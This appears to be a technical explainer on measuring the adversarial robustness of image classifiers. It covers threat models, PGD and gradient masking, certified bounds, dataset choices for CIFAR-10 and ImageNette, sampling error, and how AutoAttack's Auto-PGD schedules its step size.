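# Testing adversarial defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette with AutoAttack

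## What a robustness score measures

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". A network that labels almost every ordinary photograph correctly may still fail when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and a method of preventing such failures a defence. To judge a defence, they attack it by altering each picture in a test set within a fixed limit. The robustness score is the share of these altered pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The history of the field shows that this score is hard to measure.

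### The terms

An adversarial example is an input changed within an allowed limit so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limit forms part of the threat model, the statement of which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the definition in symbols. Let *f* be a classifier that gives each class *c* a raw score (a logit), let *x* be an image with correct label *y*, and let Δ be the set of allowed changes. A change δ succeeds if

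$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

In words, the change is allowed, and the correct class no longer has the highest score. Researchers keep Δ small enough that the true label should stay the same, so a person should still see a frog.

The size of a change to an image is commonly measured in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The largest allowed size is ε. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limits are ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) under ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 under ℓ2. A score means little without its norm and ε, because these limits allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 limit. Changing a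 single value by 0.4 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is more than ten times the ℓ∞ limit.

A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. Croce and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model completely.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 images in a test set, giving it a clean accuracy of 90%. If an attack then finds adversarial examples for 400 of those 900, the other 500 still count as correct, and the robust accuracy under that attack is 50%. The 100 images misclassified from the start count as failures too, because an attack is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

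### How an attack searches

The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label is a poor guide for a search. It stays constant over wide regions and then jumps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the usual way round this, which is to maximise a surrogate, a loss *L* that rises smoothly as the classifier's answer gets worse:

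$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

Here *p* is ∞ or 2, *d* is the number of pixel values, and the second condition keeps the result a valid image. The most common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. Its gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, which shows which way to move each one.

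The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's signs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, the update is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y) \right) \right).$$

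At step *t* the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then returns the image to the allowed set. Under ℓ∞ this is plain clipping. A pixel value that began at 0.500 may end anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531, and the projection pulls back any value that has strayed further. Under ℓ2 the attacker steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the total change if it has grown too long. The search usually starts from a random point inside the set. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the procedure is descent on the negative loss.)

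Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack that uses only gradients can be. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. This is fair evidence that more restarts would have gained little on those networks. As they acknowledged, it does not rule out a better adversarial example where gradient steps seldom reach.

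### Why the score is an upper bound

The exact robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. There are too many changes to test them all. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could change only by whole multiples of 1/255, up to 8/255 in either direction, the number of altered versions would have nearly 3,800 digits.

Reasoning about the network as a whole works better, but it gets harder as networks grow. Most networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through and turn a negative one into zero. Because each unit can be in either of two states, a naive proof for *n* units may have to split into 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time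 in the worst case. Exact results are still possible for small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) tested one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1. It found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none, so the exact robust accuracy was 95.62%. Much of the method's speed came from units that stay in one state over the whole allowed set and so need no splitting. Croce and colleagues judge that exact methods do not scale to large enough models to serve a general benchmark.

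That leaves attacks, whose evidence runs one way only. If an attack finds an adversarial example, the image is not robust, and nobody can dispute it. If the attack finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. The robust accuracy that an attack yields is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack flatters the defence. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 with attacks of different strength:

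| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, computed on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the network itself | 45.8% |

Every row tests the same network, but its measured robust accuracy is 86% under the first attack and 45.8% under the last. The last figure is the lowest these attacks reached, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

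Running several attacks can tighten the bound if an image counts as robust only when it survives all of them. Even a weaker attack helps if it succeeds on images where the others fail. In the example with 1,000 images, suppose a second attack succeeds on only 350, compared with the first attack's 400. If the first attack failed on 60 of those 350, the number of survivors falls from 500 to 440 and the bound falls from 50% to 44%.

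### Bounds from below

Certified methods give a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Certifying an image requires a proof that no allowed change to it succeeds, and the certified accuracy is the share of images with such a proof. One technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value *x* with the interval from *x* − ε to *x* + ε and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the image is safe. The intervals include combinations of values that no actual image produces, so the proof often fails for robust images, which are then left out of the certified accuracy. If a verifier proved 350 of the 1,000 images safe, the true robust accuracy would lie between 35% and 44%.

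The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack varies widely. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built a network whose outputs provably cannot change faster than its inputs, and measured both accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. At ε = 36/255, certified accuracy was 69.9% and accuracy under attack was 76.1%. At ε = 108/255, they were 40.4% and 62.6%, so the true robust accuracy could lie anywhere in the 22-point range between them.

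The lower bound may carry no information for ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports one such network with 41.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and a certified accuracy of about zero. The verifier had failed to settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the near-zero score reflects the difficulty of the proof and is not evidence that the network is fragile. A second network of the same design, trained so that its robustness could be proved, had 35.84% certified accuracy and 36.69% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the first.

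Requiring proof of robustness therefore means accepting lower accuracy. The best certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, at the same ε, is 40.39%, from a specialised architecture. For a leading model with no certificate, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the models should not be ranked by the difference between these two figures.

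### Kinds of defence, and gradient masking

Three kinds of defence recur in this report. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Random input transformations resize, crop, pad or otherwise alter the image at random before the classifier receives it. Purification passes the image through another model, often an image generator, to remove the attacker's changes before classification.

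A defence may defeat PGD by removing the adversarial examples, or by only spoiling the gradients that lead to them. The second case is called gradient masking, and it leaves the adversarial examples in place. It can arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers of voting data so confident that they often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. The limited precision of computer arithmetic then turned the gradient into zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to change the image, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image stays the same and the model appears robust.

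Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied the case in which the design of the defence itself causes the masking, and named it obfuscated gradients. They distinguished three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence is random, and a single run misleads the attacker.
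- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, such as a purifier that processes the image many times over.

They also listed signs that something is wrong: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, or a larger ε does not help the attacker. With no limit on the change, every attack should succeed on every image. Mądry and colleagues had already found a failure of this last kind in a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. An attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, leaving a classifier no way to tell what it showed.

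The symptoms are more useful for suspecting gradient masking than for ruling it out. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from outputs alone, and takes PGD's better results as confirmation that most of its models do not mask gradients. But the estimate used only 16 or 32 samples, and an attack that weak could do worse than PGD even on a model that masks gradients. The comparison also found masking in one family of models, and that finding is better supported.

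### The 2018 study

Athalye and colleagues applied this analysis to defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each time within the threat model chosen in the defence's own paper.

Thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, had a claimed accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 when combined with adversarial training. The original evaluation already showed a symptom of gradient masking, because adversarial examples made for another model reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced it to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. PixelDefend, a purification defence, fell from a claimed 46% to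 9%. A third defence resized and padded images at random, and the paper proposing it described an attack over many more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. To get past the masking, they averaged gradients over random runs (EOT) or replaced the step that caused it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (BPDA).

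The two defences that held both used adversarial training, and the stronger, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Nine papers from one conference are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole field, and those defences are now mainly of historical interest, but the fault has persisted. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines a purification defence based on image compression and finds that an attack did about as well when random noise replaced the defence's gradient, which strongly suggests that the gradient was useless to the attack.

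Experts had to tailor each of the 2018 attacks to a particular defence, and most authors, reviewers and users could not be expected to do the same. Two years later, Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation, and they attributed this to the lack of a protocol that runs without tuning for every new defence. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a minimum test. When they ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, the robust accuracy of 13 models fell by more than 10% from the published figure.

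## Choosing the test images: CIFAR-10 and ImageNette

AutoAttack uses a fixed set of attacks, but the evaluator still chooses the images and the perturbation size, and both affect the score. Evaluators usually choose CIFAR-10. ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, lets them test whether a defence also works on photographs of ordinary size.

### Where the two sets come from

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 at the University of Toronto in 2009. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, they intended it for evaluating generative models, and it later became a standard test of image classifiers. They drew the pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million images that other researchers had gathered automatically from search engines and shrunk to 32×32 pixels. Those researchers have since retracted Tiny Images, but CIFAR-10 remains in use.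 Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap ("truck" means only big trucks, and neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks). There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images in each class.

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a machine learning education and software group, made ImageNette in 2019 because testing an idea on ImageNet took too long. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, by Hugging Face's count. Howard picked ten classes that are easy to classify. Two are animals, the tench (a fish) and the English springer (a dog). The other eight are church, parachute, golf ball, French horn, chain saw, cassette player, gas pump and garbage truck. The current version has 9,469 training images and 3,925 validation images.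 It has no separate test set, so evaluators attack the validation images.

The photographs in ImageNette vary in size and shape, and most evaluations resize or crop them to 224×224 pixels. Howard also published copies with the shorter side reduced to 320 or 160 pixels. The 160-pixel copy is a poor source for a 224×224 input, because enlarging the images doesn't restore the lost detail.

### Why researchers use small sets

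Adversarial training is slow because each update of the network requires building new adversarial examples. With ten-step PGD, this adds ten forward and backward passes per update, so training takes roughly eleven times as long as usual. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, trained networks this way on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and cited training time as the reason small datasets remain popular. ImageNet has about 135 times as many training images as ImageNette. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used seven-step PGD to train on the two small datasets but only a single step for ImageNet.

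Testing also takes a lot of compute, since an attack may need hundreds of passes through the model for each image. Croce and Hein attacked the whole test set for every model except the ImageNet ones, which they tested on 1,000 images. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which proposes a purification defence, tested robustness on only 512 images because of the compute required.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) used both datasets in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They used CIFAR-10 because it is the most common benchmark in the field, but some of the image transformations they studied work poorly at low resolution. The defence they were examining came from work on ImageNet, but they lacked the resources for a thorough study with adversarial training there, so they used ImageNette, which also has large, realistic images.

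CIFAR-10 also has a long and growing record of published results to compare with. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports AutoAttack results on it at the customary ε of 8/255. ImageNette has fewer published results, and they are harder to compare because evaluators have used the dataset in different ways.

The difference in image size is large. An ImageNette image at 224×224 has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, 49 times the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. A defence that does well on one set may do less well on the other, and even the ranking of networks can change. Mo and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with vision transformers, which divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another. All the scores below are robust accuracy under AutoAttack at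 ε = 8/255:

| Network | Type | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 49.02% | 61.00% |
| Swin-Ti | Transformer | 43.98% | 71.80% |
| WRN-50-2 | Convolutional | 51.33% | 62.00% |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 44.88% | 73.80% |

The convolutional networks lead by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, as do the transformers on ImageNette. Mo and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10's low resolution explains the difference, since transformers usually train on larger images. They trained the transformers with a specially tuned recipe on both datasets, so the recipe alone does not explain the reversal.

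### What ten classes change

AutoAttack's targeted attacks test a defence more thoroughly on datasets with ten classes than on datasets with more. These attacks push an image towards a chosen wrong class, and AutoAttack tries at most nine such classes per image. CIFAR-10 and ImageNette have ten classes each, so nine targets cover every wrong class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they cover only the nine highest-scoring of the 99 wrong classes, and on ImageNet only nine of 999. The targeted attacks could then miss an adversarial example that leads to a lower-ranked class, although an untargeted attack might still find it.

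Because there are only ten classes, a classifier can also score well above zero under attack without using the image at all. One that answers "frog" to every picture gets exactly 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set right, and no attack can lower that score. Equal clean and robust accuracy at 10% is therefore a sign of failed training. This seems to have happened when Mo and colleagues trained one transformer without limiting the size of its gradients. On both sets, it scored 10.00% on unchanged images and 10.00% under AutoAttack.

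Classifying images into ten classes is easier than classifying them into 1,000 because there are fewer wrong answers, so a defence will tend to score higher on ten. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tested the same compression-based defences on ImageNette and on 1,000 random ImageNet images. On ImageNette, the accuracy of the effective defences barely changed as ε grew. On ImageNet, it started lower and dropped noticeably, though the defences generally showed the same trends. The attacks were FGSM, its iterative form and PGD, so the comparison is better evidence about the difficulty of the two tasks than about how robust the defences are.

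The choice of classes matters as well as their number. Howard made a harder companion set, ImageWoof, from ten breeds of dog. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), which studies networks trained on very small synthetic sets, reports results on both sets for an existing method with ten synthetic images per class. Clean accuracy was 66.4% on ImageNette and 38.0% on ImageWoof. Under PGD at ε = 4/255, accuracy fell to 4.6% and 0.2% respectively. Neither network was robust, so the gap in clean accuracy is more informative. An image is harder to attack when it is far from any wrong class, and ImageNette's classes, such as garbage truck and golf ball, are not much alike. CIFAR-10 contains some closer pairs, such as cat and dog.

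### Choosing ε

The larger benchmarks have customary perturbation limits. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lists the ones used by the leaderboards on RobustBench, a public collection of tested models: 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, 8/255 for CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

ImageNette has no standard value of ε. Its photographs come from ImageNet, which suggests 4/255, but researchers who also test on CIFAR-10 may prefer to use 8/255 for both, as Mo and colleagues did. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* uses both 4/255 and 8/255, and Sitawarin and colleagues used 16/255. The largest value has a precedent in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), which sets ε to 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.062, about 16/255, for ImageNet.

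These differences can make published scores misleading. Mo and colleagues reported 61.00% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet50 on ImageNette, while Sitawarin and colleagues reported 37.10% for a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. The attacker in the second evaluation could change each pixel value by twice as much. The attacks and training details also differed, so nobody can tell from the two figures which network is more robust.

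An evaluator who can choose ε should test ImageNette at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and report all three results. If only one run is possible, 8/255 allows comparison with the most results from the works discussed here. The extra runs also help check the attack, because if measured robust accuracy rises with ε, the attack at the larger ε has missed some adversarial examples.

The same ℓ2 limit is stricter for a larger image. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about 2.3/255. Over a 224×224 ImageNette image, it moves each value by only 0.33/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. An attacker may concentrate the change on fewer pixels, but the limit is still much tighter relative to the size of the image. Conversely, moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change seven times as large on ImageNette as on CIFAR-10.

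### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10

A test image should be new to the network. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, checked this for CIFAR-10. They trained a small network and used its internal features to find the training image most similar to each test image. They then inspected the pairs by eye, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 in a row showed clearly different pictures. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate in the test set, together 3.25% of the 10,000. None were exact copies. Most came from the same shot with a change of colour, position or scale, and others showed very similar scenes. Another group had put the overlap with the training set at 8%, so the figure depends on how similar two pictures must be to count as duplicates.

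One network made no errors on the test images with a duplicate in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set. But there are too few duplicates to affect the results much. When Barz and Denzler replaced them all with new images, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points across six networks, and only two networks, which were nearly equal, swapped places in the ranking.

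They measured only clean accuracy. Robust accuracy could fall more, but replacing 325 of 10,000 images cannot change any score by more than 3.25 points. A defence that held on all 325 duplicates but only half of their replacements would lose about 1.6 points of robust accuracy, which is enough to swap the ranking of two defences with close scores.

Defences that use extra training data carry a larger risk of contamination, especially if the data come from Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10 itself. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) reports removing about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images from that collection. Contamination need not raise scores by much, however. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) trained models on 300 million images and found that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results, though this finding too was about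 clean accuracy. Anyone who trains a defence on extra images should still remove the duplicates first, since it is hard to correct for them afterwards.

### ImageNette and pretrained networks

The overlap in ImageNette is much larger, and it affects any network that began with ordinary training on ImageNet. Researchers often start from a network like this because it saves time and improves the result. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so ten classes can supply 500. ImageNette's validation set has 3,925 images. At least 3,425 of these, or 87%, must come from ImageNet's training set, so the pretrained network was already trained on them and their labels.

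The problem dates from December 2019, when Howard changed the split. TensorFlow distributes both versions and lists 12,894 training and 500 validation images in the old one. The new version also has 13,394 images in total, split about 70 to 30. If the division was random, only about 147 of ImageNet's own validation images landed in the new validation set, and the overlap is closer to 96%. File names confirm that the new validation set mixes ImageNet's training and validation images. *Fastai Data block API foundations* (Perauer, 2020) shows the first three names in its tench folder. One begins "ILSVRC2012_val", which marks an ImageNet validation image, and the other two have the form of ImageNet training images.

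Mo and colleagues noticed the overlap and went back to the old version, but not everyone has. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (2023) describes convolutional networks with 1,000 outputs, the number of ImageNet classes, whose last layer the researchers replaced with a ten-output layer. They trained only this new layer on the 9,469 images and tested on the 3,925, so nearly all of each network's weights came from earlier training. Sitawarin and colleagues also pretrained all their ImageNette networks on ImageNet. The mistake is easy to make because PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.imagenette* downloads only the new version, and TensorFlow offers it as the default.

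How much the overlap raises robust accuracy is an open question. Pretraining uses the original photographs, not adversarial versions of them, and later adversarial training may erase part of what the network learned. The overlap probably still favours the pretrained network, but it should matter less when both networks in a comparison had the same pretraining than when only one was pretrained.

Someone training a new defence has two clean solutions. One is to train and test on the old version, which has only 500 test images. The other is to start from random weights, as Howard asked users of the set to do, but this can reduce robustness considerably. Mo and colleagues found that pretraining raised the robust accuracy of transformers on CIFAR-10 by about 16 points on average, and they saw a similar trend on ImageNette.

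A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the new ImageNette is harder to test fairly. The old validation set is unsuitable because about 353 of its 500 images are probably in the new training set. The only ImageNette images the network was not trained on are the files in the new validation folder whose names begin with "ILSVRC2012_val", probably about 147 of them.

### How many images are enough

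A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For robust accuracy *p* measured on *n* images, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\, 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

It is widest at *p* = 50%, where it comes to:

| Test images | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (all of CIFAR-10) | ±1.0 points |
| 3,925 (ImageNette, current version) | ±1.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
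| 512 | ±4.3 points |
| 500 (ImageNette, old version) | ±4.4 points |
| 147 | ±8.1 points |

An evaluator needs four times as many images to halve the margin of error. This margin covers only random variation in the choice of images, not adversarial examples that the attack missed.

The margin also doesn't cover randomness in the defence itself. Sitawarin and colleagues ran their randomised defence ten times and reported a clean accuracy of 89.04% ± 0.34 on ImageNette. The ±0.34 describes the variation between runs. Sampling error would add about ±1.0 percentage points at that accuracy, even with all 3,925 images.

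Two defences tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than these margins suggest, because many images are easy or hard for both. Suppose that on 1,000 images defence A alone survives on 60 and defence B alone on 30. A leads by 3 points. The images on which they agree do not affect the lead, and its margin depends mostly on the 90 where they differ:

$$\pm\, 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{90 - 30^2/1000}}{1000} \approx \pm 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

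Chance alone would therefore not easily explain the lead. If the evaluator had tested each defence on a separate set of 1,000 images and both had scored near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would have been ±4.4 points, and the same lead would have been weak evidence of a real difference. An evaluator who cannot run the full set should draw a random subset once, use it for every model, and publish the list of images.

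By this standard, some published gains are too small to count as improvements. Mo and colleagues reported that limiting the size of the gradients raised one transformer's robust accuracy on ImageNette from 73.00% to 74.00%, a difference of five images out of 500, and called the improvement notable. On the same images, the transformers beat the convolutional networks by at least 10.8 points, or 54 images, a gap that sampling error cannot plausibly explain.

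## Auto-PGD, the gradient attack that sets its own step size

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein developed to correct faults they saw in ordinary PGD. With PGD, the evaluator must choose a fixed step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. APGD adjusts the step size as it runs, so the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations.

### Three weaknesses of ordinary PGD

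PGD's fixed step size is one weakness. The best size differs between models, and a fixed step may not converge even on a convex problem, which has no false peaks. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel value is 1/255 above its original value, and the step is 2/255. PGD moves the value up by 2/255, overshooting the peak, then moves it back to where it began, and repeats this for the rest of the run. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that such cycles occurred often on real classifiers, always on the boundary of the allowed set.

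PGD also uses the same step size whether it has 50 iterations or 1,000. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, and extremely small steps don't give better results either. Doldo and colleagues gave PGD up to 1,000 steps per image on three CIFAR-10 models and stopped each run as soon as it returned to an earlier point, because any further steps would only have repeated the cycle. Among the images that survived the attack, the median run stopped after 33 steps on one model, 40 on another and 442 on the third. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to how strong a PGD attack was.

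The remaining weakness is that PGD doesn't adjust to its progress, so it keeps the same step size even when the loss has stopped rising.

### One step of APGD

APGD adds momentum to the PGD update, so each move keeps part of the previous one. In the formula below, η is the step size and α is the weight on the new move (in the earlier PGD formula, α was the step size). Under ℓ∞, the update is

$$z^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left( x^{(t)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y) \right) \right),$$

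$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha\,(z^{(t+1)} - x^{(t)}) + (1-\alpha)(x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)}) \right).$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves the image 75% of the way to that point (α = 0.75) and adds a quarter of the previous move. Under ℓ2, the step uses the gradient scaled to length one instead of the gradient's signs. Each iteration takes about as much compute as a PGD iteration.

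The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the range in which a pixel value may move. With ε = 8/255, that is 16/255. Suppose a pixel value is 3/255 above its original and was 1/255 above it one step earlier. If the gradient points up, a PGD step would take it to 19/255 above, which the projection clips to 8/255. APGD moves the value 75% of the way from 3/255 to 8/255 (3.75/255) and adds a quarter of the last move (0.5/255), so it ends 7.25/255 above the original. If the gradient points down, the value ends 4.75/255 below. Steps this large let the attack explore the whole allowed set before it settles on one part.

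### When APGD halves the step

APGD reviews its progress at checkpoints, which it places at fixed fractions of the budget:

$$p_0 = 0, \quad p_1 = 0.22, \quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\}.$$

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, down to a minimum of 6%. At each checkpoint APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

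- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint (ρ = 0.75).
- APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles in which the loss rises slowly for several steps, drops sharply and then rises slowly again. Most steps in such a cycle raise the loss, but the attack makes no overall progress.

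Whenever APGD halves the step, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. A smaller step searches a smaller area, so it makes sense to search around the best image. With 100 iterations, the budget AutoAttack uses for each run, the schedule is:

| Checkpoint (iteration) | 22 | 41 | 57 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since the last one | 22 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
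| Rises needed to meet the 75% rule | 17 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

If APGD halves the step at all eight checkpoints, it ends at 1/256 of its starting size.

With a larger iteration budget, the checkpoints are further apart. In a 1,000-iteration run the first comes at iteration 220, so the attack explores for longer before it can reduce its step size. Croce and Hein found that the loss then rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Stopping a 1,000-iteration run after 100 iterations is therefore not equivalent to a 100-iteration run, which has eight checkpoints at which it can reduce the step size.

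Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, halves the step size when exactly 75% of the steps raised the loss, whereas the published rule keeps it. With 100 iterations, this matters only at iteration 57, the one checkpoint where exactly 75% is possible (12 of 16 steps). The library's default of ten iterations matters much more. Rounding then puts a checkpoint after the second step and every later step, so a single step that fails to raise the loss is enough to halve the step size. Evaluations that use the library should set the number of steps to 100.

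### A run on one image

In an invented example, an attacker runs APGD with the cross-entropy loss on a picture of a frog, with ε = 8/255 and 100 iterations. The loss starts at 0.20, which means the classifier gives "frog" a probability of 82%.

| Checkpoint | Steps that raised the loss | Best loss so far | What APGD does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 13 of 22 | 0.41 | Halves the step from 16/255 to 8/255 and returns to the best image |
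| 41 | 16 of 19 | 0.58 | Keeps the step at 8/255 |
| 57 | 13 of 16 | 0.58 | Halves the step to 4/255 and returns to the best image |

At iteration 22 the loss has more than doubled, but only 13 steps raised it and the rule requires 17, so APGD halves the step size. The original step was probably too large and kept overshooting. The smaller step works well, and APGD keeps it at iteration 41. By iteration 57 the loss has risen in 13 of 16 steps, which satisfies the 75% rule, but the best loss is still 0.58, as it was at iteration 41. Since APGD did not halve the step at that checkpoint, the second condition applies. APGD halves the step to 4/255 and restarts from the image with loss 0.58. At iteration 64 the loss reaches 0.80. The classifier now gives "frog" a probability of 45% and "bird" 50%, so the attack has succeeded.

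The image with the highest loss is not always an adversarial example. If "frog" has a probability of 30% and each of the other nine classes has about 8%, the cross-entropy loss is 1.20, higher than in the successful attack above, but the classifier still predicts "frog". Torchattacks therefore stores any misclassified image it finds separately from the image with the highest loss, and counts the attack as successful even if later steps restore the correct label.

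### How much the step rule gains

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, 31 of them on CIFAR-10. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They repeated the comparison with three losses: cross-entropy, the CW loss (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one) and the DLR loss, which divides a similar difference by another difference of logits.

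| Loss | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum at ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six PGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Of the six PGD versions, the one with momentum and a step size of ε/4 most often did best. APGD improved on that version's average by 0.8 points with the cross-entropy loss and 1.9 points with the DLR loss. Two of the 32 models counted as APGD wins were ties. APGD beat the best PGD version on the other 30, but by half a point or less on 24 of them.

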